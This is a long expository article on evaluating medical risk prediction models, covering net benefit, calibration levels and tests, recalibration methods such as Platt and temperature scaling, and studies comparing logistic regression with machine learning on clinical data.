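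In decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is small or not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing a bus route that takes 30 minutes on average over one that takes 35, which is sensible even if the difference might be due to chance. The comparison works when both options are equally burdensome to adopt. For models that require a scan or a biopsy, Vickers and Elkin suggested subtracting a "test harm" from the net benefit. If doctors would use a perfect test on at most 50 patients to find one case, the harm is 1/50, or 0.02, and the net benefit of 0.056 falls to 0.036.

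### Whose threshold?

The main objection to net benefit is that nobody knows the right threshold. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The right threshold also differs between patients. A man with young children may want a prostate biopsy at a 3% risk of aggressive cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want one only at a much higher risk.

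Vickers and colleagues reply that a model is useless without a threshold, because it cannot guide a decision if nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low. They also offer ways to find a threshold. One is to ask doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one aggressive cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. Another is to compare a treatment's benefit with its harm. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, the threshold is a 10% risk of heart attack, because at that risk the drug also prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

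Analysts draw a curve instead of calculating one number because patients differ. If one model is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, doctors can disagree about the threshold and still agree about the model. But the range can be wide. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who uses the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one who uses 40% accepts 1.5. If the curves of two models cross within the range, the better model depends on the threshold, and comparing AUROCs would hide this.

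### Thirty-two measures and two tests

By the 2020s researchers had so many performance measures to choose from that a topic group of STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods, set out to sort them. The group's guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 and assesses 32 measures on two criteria. The first is whether the measure is proper, meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than the correct risks. The second is whether it measures only statistical performance or, if it goes further, properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of mistake.

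| Type of measure | Pass both tests | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC | AUPRC, AUROC over part of the curve |
| Calibration | Intercept, slope and four others | None |
| Overall | Brier score, log score and five others | Mean absolute error, gap between average risks |
| Classification | None | Accuracy, F1, sensitivity, specificity and seven others |
| Clinical utility | Net benefit, standardized net benefit, expected cost | None |

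Seventeen measures pass both tests and 14 pass one. The only measure to fail both is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Like the AUPRC, F1 ignores true negatives, and it also depends on which outcome the analyst calls the event. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX selected 578 of the 894 women in the test described earlier, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. Of the 316 it did not select, 20 had malignant tumours. F1 for these classifications is 0.82 if the event is a malignant tumour and 0.76 if it is a benign one.

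The tests can expose measures that give the wrong model a better score, as the ADNEX example shows. ADNEX's predicted risks were too low in these women, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated them with Cox's two-parameter equation. This raised most of the risks and put more women above the 10% threshold.

| Measure | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
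| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

A researcher who chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would keep the miscalibrated one. The recalibrated model finds about 13 more cancers but also selects about 105 more women with benign tumours, so it makes about 92 more errors in total. At a threshold of 10%, the 105 false positives do about as much harm as 12 missed cancers, so the two versions are almost equally useful. The two-category NRI, which is the change in sensitivity minus the change in the false positive rate, would be −0.20 for recalibration. A researcher using the NRI could therefore also choose a miscalibrated model, even at a cut-point that doctors use.

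The case also shows that a high AUROC, here 0.91, is weak evidence that a model is useful. At a threshold of 10%, operating on all 894 women as if they had cancer would have a net benefit of 0.428, and ADNEX adds only 0.014. The gain is small because almost half the women had cancer, and a doctor who will accept nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer has little reason not to operate. It is still equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

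### What machine learning papers would have to change

Machine learning papers often compare models in a table of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, counting every patient with a predicted risk above 50% as positive. The STRATOS group recommends AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks by outcome, which would replace most of that table. Papers could still report sensitivity and specificity together as descriptive measures, and likewise positive and negative predictive values. A reader can calculate net benefit from sensitivity, specificity, the event rate and the threshold.

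A cut-off of 50% is appropriate only if a false positive is as bad as a missed event, which is rare in medicine. The usual alternative in machine learning is to choose the cut-off with the best F1 or the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the data, but the weight this gives to each kind of error may not match the harm it does. Van Calster and colleagues similarly argue that an unusual event rate is no reason to change the measure, because the harm from a mistake depends on the treatment rather than on how common the event is among the patients.

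Developers would also need to compare each model with treating everyone and treating nobody, not only with other models. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model is 76% accurate at a threshold of 10%, while treating nobody is 90% accurate even though no patient benefits. Developers who claim that a model would be useful in a hospital have to name the decision it is for, and a benchmark data set may not specify one. Van Calster and colleagues do not extend their advice to tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives are not well defined.

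## Levels of calibration and how to measure and repair it, 1980 to 2026

Truett and colleagues compared expected and observed cases of heart disease in tenths of predicted risk, but readers had to judge whether the numbers were close enough. In 1980 David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow turned this comparison into a statistical test. An ordinary chi-square test needs many patients with identical predictor values, but almost every patient has a unique combination once a model includes age or blood pressure. Hosmer and Lemeshow therefore sorted patients by predicted risk and divided them into groups, usually ten of equal size.

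In each group, the sum of the predicted risks gives the expected number of events. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, write the statistic as a sum over the groups:

HL = Σ [(O₁ − E₁)²/E₁ + (O₀ − E₀)²/E₀]

O₁ and E₁ are the observed and expected numbers of patients with the event, and O₀ and E₀ are the numbers without it. Suppose 100 patients have an average predicted risk of 20%, and 28 of them have the event. This group contributes 8²/20 + 8²/80 = 4 to the total. In new patients, each group contributes about 1 on average if the model is well calibrated, so ten groups should total about 10. A total above 18.3 is significant at the 5% level. The limit is lower in the development data, at 15.5, because fitting the model has brought the expected and observed numbers closer together.

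### Why statisticians turned against the test

The result depends heavily on the number of patients. If the group above had 1,000 patients and the same percentages, it would contribute 40 instead of 4. *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) reports simulations in which intensive care patients' actual mortality differed from predicted mortality by only 0.4%. The test rejected the model in 10% of data sets with 5,000 patients, 34% of those with 10,000 and all of those with 50,000.

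In small samples the test has the opposite fault and often fails to detect poor models. Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, obtained the data behind nine published models whose authors had relied on the test. They built larger models from the same data and found that the published ones often missed useful information. This standard is slightly unfair, since a model can omit a good predictor and still be well calibrated. But a high p-value is weak evidence that a model is adequate, although authors often present it as support.

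The p-value also depends on how the groups are formed. In the 1990s, six statistical packages gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.16 for the same fitted model because they formed the groups differently. Henzi and colleagues tested one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan with different groupings and got p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have picked a grouping that gave the result they wanted.

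If an analyst offsets overfitting by multiplying a model's coefficients by 0.80 (shrinkage), the calibration slope in the development data becomes 1/0.80 = 1.25. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test can then reject the model for poor fit, although the slope in new patients should now be close to 1. In *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated ridge regressions whose equations had the correct form. At the penalty that gave the most accurate risks, the test rejected between 92% and 100% of these models.

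Ebrahim's real-data example is a model that diagnoses glaucoma from 62 measurements of the optic disc in 196 eyes. Its AUROC was 0.905, but the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value was below 0.00001 and the calibration slope was 2.43. After a correction for shrinkage, the evidence against the model was more than a thousand times weaker. Ebrahim concludes that the model should be recalibrated, not rebuilt. But recalibrating it on the same 196 eyes would undo the shrinkage, so data from other eyes are needed to show whether the predicted risks are really not extreme enough.

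Van Calster and colleagues advised against the test in 2019, partly because a p-value does not show what kind of miscalibration a model has or how much, but Henzi and colleagues describe it as still the favourite way to check calibration. In *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Ebrahim (2026) compared about 30 tests, including several that are more powerful, and still recommends looking at a calibration plot as well.

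### Four levels of calibration

"Well calibrated" can mean several things. In 2016 Van Calster and colleagues defined four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be true | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | Calibration intercept |
| Weak | The risks are also neither too extreme nor too modest overall | Calibration intercept and slope |
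| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, that proportion have the event | Smoothed calibration curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of predictor values | Seldom possible |

In an earlier example, a model gave 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 70%. The event occurred in 20 patients in the first group and 60 in the second. The average prediction was 40%, the same as the event rate, so the model had mean calibration. But its calibration slope was 0.59, so it was not weakly calibrated.

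Van Calster and colleagues used simulated patients to show how the other levels differ. In one simulation, risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but they fitted a model that used its raw value. Among the 10,000 development patients, the calibration intercept was 0 and the calibration slope was 1, as they always are after ordinary logistic regression. The smoothed calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal, so the model was weakly but not moderately calibrated. Leaving out a strong interaction between two predictors had the same effect.

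Another simulation used four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. The tested model had two coefficients that were too large and two that were too small. These errors cancelled out among patients with the same predicted risk, so the calibration curve was perfect. But the event rates for the 81 combinations were scattered on both sides of the curve, so the model was moderately but not strongly calibrated.

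Van Calster and colleagues achieved strong calibration only by fitting the correct equation to ten million simulated patients and testing it on another ten million. With 10,000 patients for each step, the calibration slope was 1.00, but the event rates for the 81 combinations of predictor values still did not match the predictions. In practice, researchers don't know the correct equation, and with continuous predictors they may have only one patient for each combination. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian and warn that pursuing it encourages complicated models that overfit.

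### Why moderate calibration is enough to avoid harm

Van Calster and colleagues also proved that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody. Take patients with a predicted risk of r, and let the decision threshold be t. If the model is moderately calibrated, a proportion r of them have the event. Treating one of them therefore adds r true positives and 1 − r false positives on average, and the contribution to net benefit is:

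r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t)

This contribution is positive when the patient's risk is above the threshold and negative when it is below. At a threshold of 10%, treating a patient with a risk of 30% adds 0.22, and treating one with a risk of 4% subtracts 0.07. Doctors who follow the model treat exactly the patients whose contribution is positive. Treating nobody would lose those contributions, and treating everyone would add the negative ones.

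The proof holds only if r is the actual event rate among those patients. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not ensure this, so a weakly calibrated model can still do harm. Moderate calibration prevents harm but does not guarantee a benefit. A model that gives everyone the event rate is moderately calibrated, and following it means treating either everyone or nobody. In one of the simulations, recalibrating an overfitted model to the moderate level removed the harm it had done at some thresholds, but the true model still had a higher net benefit.

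This kind of harm seems common. Ebrahim cites an analysis by Gulati and colleagues (2022) that covered 158 external validations of 104 cardiovascular models and found a risk of harm at some plausible threshold in 91% of cases.

### Calibration within many groups

Moderate calibration can hide errors that affect whole groups of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have the event. Overall, 20% of the patients have the event, as predicted, but the predicted risk is twice the observed rate for men and only two-thirds of the observed rate for women.

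*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration. The developer chooses groups, which can overlap, such as women, people over 70 and smokers. Within each group, the predicted risks must match the event rates to within a small margin. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, treat multicalibration as a strengthened form of ordinary calibration that takes account of patients' characteristics. Multicalibration lies between moderate calibration, where the only group is the whole population, and strong calibration, where every combination of predictor values is a group.

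The usual algorithm starts from an existing model and searches each group for patients with similar predicted risks whose event rate clearly differs from those predictions. It shifts their predicted risks to match the event rate and searches again, because correcting the risks of women may disturb those of people over 70. The search has to end because each shift lowers the average squared error. In the example, moving the men to 10% and the women to 30% lowers it by 0.01. The 2017 paper proves that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups and that it only has to be slightly more complex than a description of the groups. The groups have to be large because the algorithm would otherwise fit chance differences between them.

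In 2021, Barda and colleagues tried the method on two established models, the pooled cohort equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* summarizes the design. For each model, the researchers used the records of more than a million people from the Israeli health organization Clalit and defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They recalibrated the models on 70% of the people and tested them on the other 30%, where the models were much better calibrated within the groups than before.

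Every group had at least 5,000 people, so the study does not show whether the method helps small minorities, for whom a model is most likely to be wrong. The test also used people from the same health organization, so the corrections might not hold elsewhere.

### Calibration curves and their averages

An analyst can draw a calibration curve by plotting the event rate in each tenth of predicted risk and joining the points, but the result depends on the grouping. Most methodologists prefer a smoothed curve. Loess, a common smoothing method, estimates the event rate at a predicted risk of 20% from patients with predicted risks near 20%, giving the closest ones the most weight, and repeats this across the whole range. The curve is below the diagonal where predicted risks are too high and above it where they are too low. A smoothed curve needs more data than the intercept and slope do. Van Calster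 and colleagues suggested at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for the curve, compared with 100 of each for the intercept and slope.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) reduces the curve to one number, its average distance from the diagonal:

ICI = (1/n) Σ |g(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is a patient's predicted risk and g(pᵢ) is the height of the curve at that risk. Two related measures, E50 and E90, are the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances. Machine learning researchers more often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which traditionally replaces the curve with groups, or bins, of patients with similar predictions:

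ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Bin k has nₖ patients, an average predicted risk of pₖ and an event rate of oₖ. For the 200 patients with predicted risks of 10% and 70%, the ECE is 0.10 because both predictions are off by ten percentage points.

Medical readers should check how a machine learning paper calculated its ECE. Many papers use the model's confidence, which is the predicted probability of the likelier outcome, so risks of 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence. If 20% of the patients in a 10% risk group have the event, and so do all the patients in an equally large 90% risk group, the likelier outcome is correct for 80% of the first group and 100% of the second. The average is 90%, so the ECE is zero, although both predicted risks are ten percentage points too low. Resin and colleagues place this kind of calibration among the weakest in their hierarchy.

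### Why small groups look worse than they are

The ICI and the ECE are both too high on average, especially in small samples, because they use the absolute values of the estimated errors. Suppose the true calibration error at some predicted risk is 0.01, and half of all samples give an estimate of −0.02 while the other half give +0.04. The estimates average 0.01, the true value, but their absolute values average 0.03.

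Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the negative estimates fold onto the positive side. At one point on their hypothetical calibration curve, the true error was 0.010 and the average estimate of its size was 0.025. At another, the true error was 0.045 and the average estimate was 0.047, because few estimates were on the wrong side of zero. Both figures imply a standard error of about 0.03, which would make even a perfectly calibrated model appear to be wrong by 0.024 on average.

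Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect on whole curves with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and another to 500 of these, then tested both on random samples of the remaining 32,000. The table shows the average ICI over 100 repetitions, with corrected values from a method called global inversion.

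| Patients tested | Model from 8,830: ICI | Corrected | Model from 500: ICI | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The model from 8,830 patients looks three times as badly calibrated in 500 patients as in 32,000, although the model and the population are the same. A hospital that compared the model's calibration in a majority group of 32,000 and a minority group of 500 would probably conclude that the model was unfair to the minority, even if it was equally accurate for both. This small-sample bias could also hide real unfairness, because a hospital that knows about it may attribute a real problem in a small group to sample size.

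Global inversion shrinks the error curve by a single factor. The software chooses the factor so that the shrunken curve, if it were the true one, would produce the observed average error once sampling noise was added. In the 500-patient tests of the better model, this removed about two thirds of the bias. It overcorrected slightly in some simulations of miscalibrated models, and it cannot remove the random variation between small samples. Analysts still need a confidence interval for each group, and an ordinary bootstrap interval for the ICI will never include zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

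The ECE's bias also depends on the number of bins. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 patients risks close to 20%, its ECE will be about 0.03 with five bins and about 0.06 with twenty. Comparing ECE values from papers with different bins or sample sizes is therefore unwise.

### A coronary artery model in Innsbruck

Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression that predicts obstructive coronary artery disease in patients with stable chest pain. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% had it. The AUROC was 0.69, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the calibration slope was 0.63.

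The intercept means that the odds of disease were on average only about a third (e^−1.04 = 0.35) of what the model implied. Since 44% of the patients had the disease, the average predicted risk must have been roughly 65%. This is surprising, because a model would normally be expected to predict risks that are too low in a clinic where the disease is more common. The Innsbruck patients' predictors must have indicated very high risk, but many of the patients did not have the disease. Perhaps doctors there recorded symptoms differently or selected patients for testing differently. The two numbers are not enough to show which explanation is right.

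The calibration slope of 0.63 probably reflects weaker predictor effects in Innsbruck than in the original centres. A slope this low usually suggests overfitting, but the development data contained about 1,760 patients with the disease, so severe overfitting was unlikely unless the developers had tried hundreds of parameters.

### Correcting the intercept, the slope or the whole model

The simplest repair is to add the calibration intercept to every patient's logit, which restores mean calibration. This suits a model such as eFalls, which predicts whether an older person will need hospital care for a fall or fracture. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* reports that the model ranked patients well in Bradford, England, with a c statistic of 0.816, but overestimated risk across the whole range. Adding the calibration intercept of −0.874 to the logit lowers a predicted risk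 of 20% to 9%.

In Innsbruck the risks were also too extreme, so the slope needs correcting as well. Logistic recalibration does this with Cox's two-parameter equation, which restores weak calibration. The intercept has to be estimated again alongside the slope, and the published figures imply a value of about −0.73:

corrected logit = −0.73 + 0.63 × original logit

| Original risk | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected |
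|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 26% | 33% |
| 20% | 8% | 17% |

Correcting only the intercept would make the average predicted risk right but leave low-risk patients with predicted risks far too low. A patient with an original predicted risk of 20% would be given a risk of 8%, about half the better estimate.

Both corrections leave the AUROC at 0.69. Refitting estimates every coefficient again on local data, so it can change how patients rank by predicted risk. It should achieve moderate calibration if the equation has a suitable form, and it improved calibration in Innsbruck, where over 2,000 patients had the disease. But refitting brings back the risk of overfitting, so a hospital with 50 events would be better off estimating one or two parameters than a dozen.

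Recalibration can leave substantial errors. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested four models on African migrants in Europe, middle-aged people in Soweto and a Swedish cohort. Correcting the intercept and slope brought the slopes close to 1 in every cohort, as it is designed to do, but errors remained, and the model with the smallest error differed between cohorts. In the Swedish cohort, FINDRISK had the lowest integrated calibration index (ICI), at 0.5%, and DESIR had the highest, at 2.3%. In Soweto, DESIR had the lowest, at 1.2%, and FINDRISK had the highest.

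### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Machine learning researchers developed their own methods of recalibration. John Platt proposed the best known in 1999 for support vector machines, which produce a score instead of a probability. Platt scaling turns a score s into a risk P by fitting two numbers, A and B:

P = 1/(1 + e^(As + B)), and therefore logit P = −B − A × s

If the score is the logit of a model's predicted risk, this becomes:

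logit P = −B − A × logit(predicted risk)

Platt's equation is Cox's equation from 1958 with −B in place of a and −A in place of b. The guide to the CalibrationCurves package on CRAN, the archive of R software, gives the same equation for a logistic calibration curve. Platt's method estimates the two numbers slightly differently from Cox's because it replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values to reduce overfitting.

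Platt scaling is equivalent to logistic recalibration only when the score is the logit of the predicted risk. Some analysts use the predicted risk itself as the score. No choice of the parameters A and B then leaves every risk unchanged, so Platt scaling can make a perfectly calibrated model worse.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized for neural networks in 2017, divides every logit by a single temperature, T. For a yes-or-no event, this is Cox's equation with the constant, a, fixed at 0 and b equal to 1/T. A temperature of 1.6 changes a risk of 90% to 80% and leaves 50% unchanged. It also changes 2% to 8%, which would be a serious mistake if about 2% of patients have the event. Temperature scaling could not repair the Innsbruck model either, because that model's risks were too high around 50% as well. There is seldom a good reason to leave out the constant when predicting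 medical risks.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular equation. It finds the recalibrated risks with the best log score, on the condition that a patient with a higher original risk never gets a lower new one. The software goes through the patients in order of risk and, wherever the event rate falls when it should rise, pools the neighbouring patients and gives them their average. From lowest to highest risk, the outcomes of the seven invented patients are:

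0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

The third and fourth patients are in the wrong order, as are the fifth and sixth, so each of the four gets a risk of 50%. The recalibrated risks are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 100%. With thousands of patients, this method can correct a curve of almost any rising shape and so achieve moderate calibration, which the two-parameter equation cannot always do. But in this example of seven, two patients get a risk of 0%, and the log score would be infinite if a similar patient later had the event.

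All these methods adjust the risks without explaining why they were wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticizes researchers for routinely recalibrating models this way. It cites studies that recalibrated the Framingham model for Japanese American men, Native American women and Indigenous Australians, among others, without discussing the cause of the miscalibration. The cause can determine whether recalibration is safe. If a hospital fails to record some heart attacks, a correct model will seem to predict too many, and recalibrating it will give patients risks that are too low. Recalibration can also make risks too low when a model works well. Doctors treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of them have heart attacks, and recalibration then lowers the predicted risks of similar patients, who may no longer get the treatment.

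## Regression against machine learning on medical records, 2001 to 2026

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, divided modelers into two cultures. One assumes an equation for how the outcome arises, such as a logistic regression, and estimates its coefficients. The other treats that process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first approach and should judge models by how well they predict new cases.

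In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (2019), Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues call Breiman's article the seminal reference on the subject. They define machine learning as methods that learn directly and automatically from data. Under this definition, ridge and lasso count as regression because the analyst still specifies the equation. Other researchers count anything beyond basic regression as machine learning, and this choice can change which approach appears to perform better.

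### The case for flexible models

Suppose a drug is dangerous only for people with kidney disease. Patients with the disease who take the drug have a 40% risk of an adverse event, and everyone else has a 10% risk. If the four combinations of drug and disease are equally common, a logistic regression with one coefficient for each predictor predicts a risk of about 5% for patients with neither, 15% for patients with one and 35% for patients with both. An interaction term would correct this, but the analyst has to think of including it, and 19 predictors make 171 possible pairs. A decision tree can find this interaction in two splits without the analyst specifying it.

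Both models in this example have an AUROC of 0.69. The regression still ranks patients with both predictors highest, and the order of the other three groups doesn't affect the AUROC because their true risks are the same. A study that compares only AUROCs can therefore miss an advantage of a flexible model.

Regression also needs a table in which each column means the same thing for every patient. Age meets this requirement, but the brightness of one pixel in a chest scan doesn't, because that pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Doctors who use the Mayo model therefore look at the nodule and enter a 1 if its edge is spiky. A neural network can take the scan itself as input, or an ECG or a page of notes.

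Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, applied this argument to hospital data. They cite a review in which models developed from electronic records used a median of 27 variables, although a record may contain thousands. They also repeat a common estimate that 80% of the effort in an analysis goes into preparing the data, which analysts traditionally do again for every outcome.

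### Why many statisticians were sceptical

Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, whereas people nearly always agree on what a handwritten 7 is. It therefore takes many patients to estimate a single risk. In a subgroup of 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed proportion has a standard error of three percentage points, so an analyst could not reliably tell that risk from one of 15%. An algorithm that searches hundreds of such subgroups will find many differences that are due to chance.

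Medical data sets are also small by the standards of machine learning. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024), in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression*, point out that a hospital database typically covers a few hundred thousand patients, of whom only a small percentage have the disease of interest. Developers of translation software typically have tens of millions of sentence pairs.

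Suttaket and colleagues add that medical researchers have already done much of the work of finding useful features, which a neural network does itself in other fields. A network that recognizes faces has to build features out of pixels, while a diabetes model can start with HbA1c, a blood test that years of research have shown to be a good indicator of blood glucose. Researchers also tend to keep predictors that work well on their own, which suits an equation that adds up separate effects.

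The logit scale also accounts for some apparent interactions. Even without an interaction term, a spiky edge in the Mayo model adds far more percentage points to a risk of 31% than to a risk of 1%.

### The GUSTO heart-attack trial

*A Comparison of Statistical Learning Methods on the GUSTO Database* (Ennis, Hinton and colleagues, 1998) was an early test on a large data set, published before Breiman's article. It used data from the heart-attack trial on which Sadatsafavi and colleagues later tested the integrated calibration index. The team was very unlikely to be hostile to new methods, since it included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Robert Tibshirani, who had introduced the lasso two years earlier.

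Kerry Lee and colleagues had already published a logistic regression predicting death within 30 days in these patients, with a few nonlinear terms and one interaction. Ennis and colleagues refitted it to two thirds of the 40,830 patients, developed the competing models on the same two thirds, and tested all the models on the remaining 13,610.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, age and Killip class only | 0.787 |
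| Logistic regression, all predictors, no curves or interactions | 0.818 |
| Lee's logistic regression | 0.820 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.819 |
| Adaptive splines, all interactions allowed | 0.810 |
| Neural networks | 0.815 to 0.817 |
| Single classification tree | 0.752 |

Killip class grades the severity of heart failure after a heart attack. Ennis and colleagues made a serious attempt to build good networks. They tried sizes up to 1,000 hidden units, found that size made little difference, and in two of the three final versions averaged the predictions of 15 networks, each trained on a different bootstrap sample. The development data contained about 1,900 deaths, or roughly 90 for each input to the networks, so a shortage of patients does not obviously explain the networks' performance.

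Ennis and colleagues were surprised and offered three explanations. First, Lee's team had chosen its model using all the patients, including those later used as the test group. This probably made little difference to the comparison, because even the version without curves or interactions had an AUROC of 0.818. Second, the outcomes were noisy. The best model accounted for only about 20% of the deviance, a measure derived from the log score, and Ennis and colleagues suspected that flexible methods do best when outcomes are more predictable. Third, Killip class already combines information from many of the other predictors, which leaves less for an algorithm to discover.

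The choice of predictors may have helped regression more than any of these. The full database held over 100 variables, but every method received only the 17 that Lee's team had kept for its regression. A specialist advised that few of the others were of clinical interest, but leaving them out meant the algorithms could not detect any that matter only in combination with another variable.

### How many events each method needs

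van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, asked how much data each method needs before its performance settles. They started with three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with serious brain injuries and 3,181 with minor head injuries. To get large samples, they copied each group between 6 and 20 times.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues then fitted five methods to each enlarged group and treated each fitted model in turn as the truth, drawing new outcomes at random from its predicted risks. Every method was therefore tested once on outcomes generated by its own kind of model. Half the patients formed a test set, and the researchers developed models on increasingly large samples of the other half, with 100 repetitions at each size. They called a method's performance stable once the optimism in its AUROC fell below 0.01.

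Logistic regression generally needed about 20 to 50 events per variable, though it needed 18 to 23 in the brain injury data and usually 55 to 127 in the cancer data. Neural networks and support vector machines, which separate patients by a boundary in the space of their predictors, often still had too much optimism at 200 events per variable. Random forests met the standard only twice, at 163 events per variable in the brain injury data and 850 in the cancer data, both times when a forest had generated the outcomes.

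This standard penalises random forests too heavily, because a forest can fit its own development data almost perfectly and still predict well elsewhere. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that forests did about as well as regression in the test sets. The AUROC in the test set is a better guide to how well a model would predict in a hospital, and regression also needed the least data for this measure to level off. When the methods were given all the development data, which one did best depended on which model had been used to generate the simulated outcomes.

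| Patients | Regression is true: regression, forest | Forest is true: regression, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 0.797, 0.784 | 0.880, 0.929 |
| Brain injury | 0.806, 0.744 | 0.817, 0.988 |
| Minor head injury | 0.786, 0.728 | 0.903, 0.916 |

For brain injuries, a random forest gained far more than regression when a forest had generated the outcomes, but those outcomes were implausibly easy to predict. No doctor can predict deaths after a brain injury with an AUROC of 0.99, and the real model that Nieboer and colleagues tested in 14 studies never exceeded 0.85. The forest that generated the outcomes had probably memorized individual patients from the ten copies of each in its data, and so given them risks close to 0 or 1, which left little noise in the outcomes.

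Van der Ploeg and colleagues also used default settings wherever they could, and they say that nonlinear effects were not a major issue in any of the three patient groups, so the flexible methods had few such effects to detect. The simulations are good evidence that regression needs fewer patients, but weaker evidence about which method is best once there are enough patients.

### Google's hospital-record networks

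Rajkomar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had far more data. They used the complete records of 216,221 hospital stays in San Francisco and Chicago, more than 46 billion data points in all. The records included every drug order, laboratory result and nursing entry, and those from Chicago also included doctors' notes. Three kinds of neural network processed each record in chronological order, and the researchers combined their predictions.

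For comparison, they fitted logistic regressions modelled on published scores. The one that predicted deaths used 28 predictors, mostly vital signs and common blood tests. In each pair of AUROCs below, the first is for San Francisco and the second is for Chicago.

| Outcome | Networks | Regression with few predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.68 |
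| Stay of at least seven days | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.74 |

To find 80% of the patients who would die, doctors in San Francisco would have had to assess 14.3 patients for each one they found with the regression, nearly twice the 7.4 they would have had to assess with the networks.

But the networks had tens of thousands of predictors and the regressions had a few dozen, so the table can't separate the benefit of using a network from the benefit of having more information. Rajkomar and colleagues also fitted two regressions to all the predictors, as Tangchitnob (2023) describes in a set of *Journal Club* slides. One ignored the timing of events, and the other sorted events into five periods, from the past day to more than a year ago.

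These regressions performed nearly as well as the networks. Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record Data*, describe their results as very close to those of the combined networks or within the margin of error for all three outcomes. Suttaket and colleagues complain that the table of regression results was "sequestered on the fourth last page" of the supplementary material.

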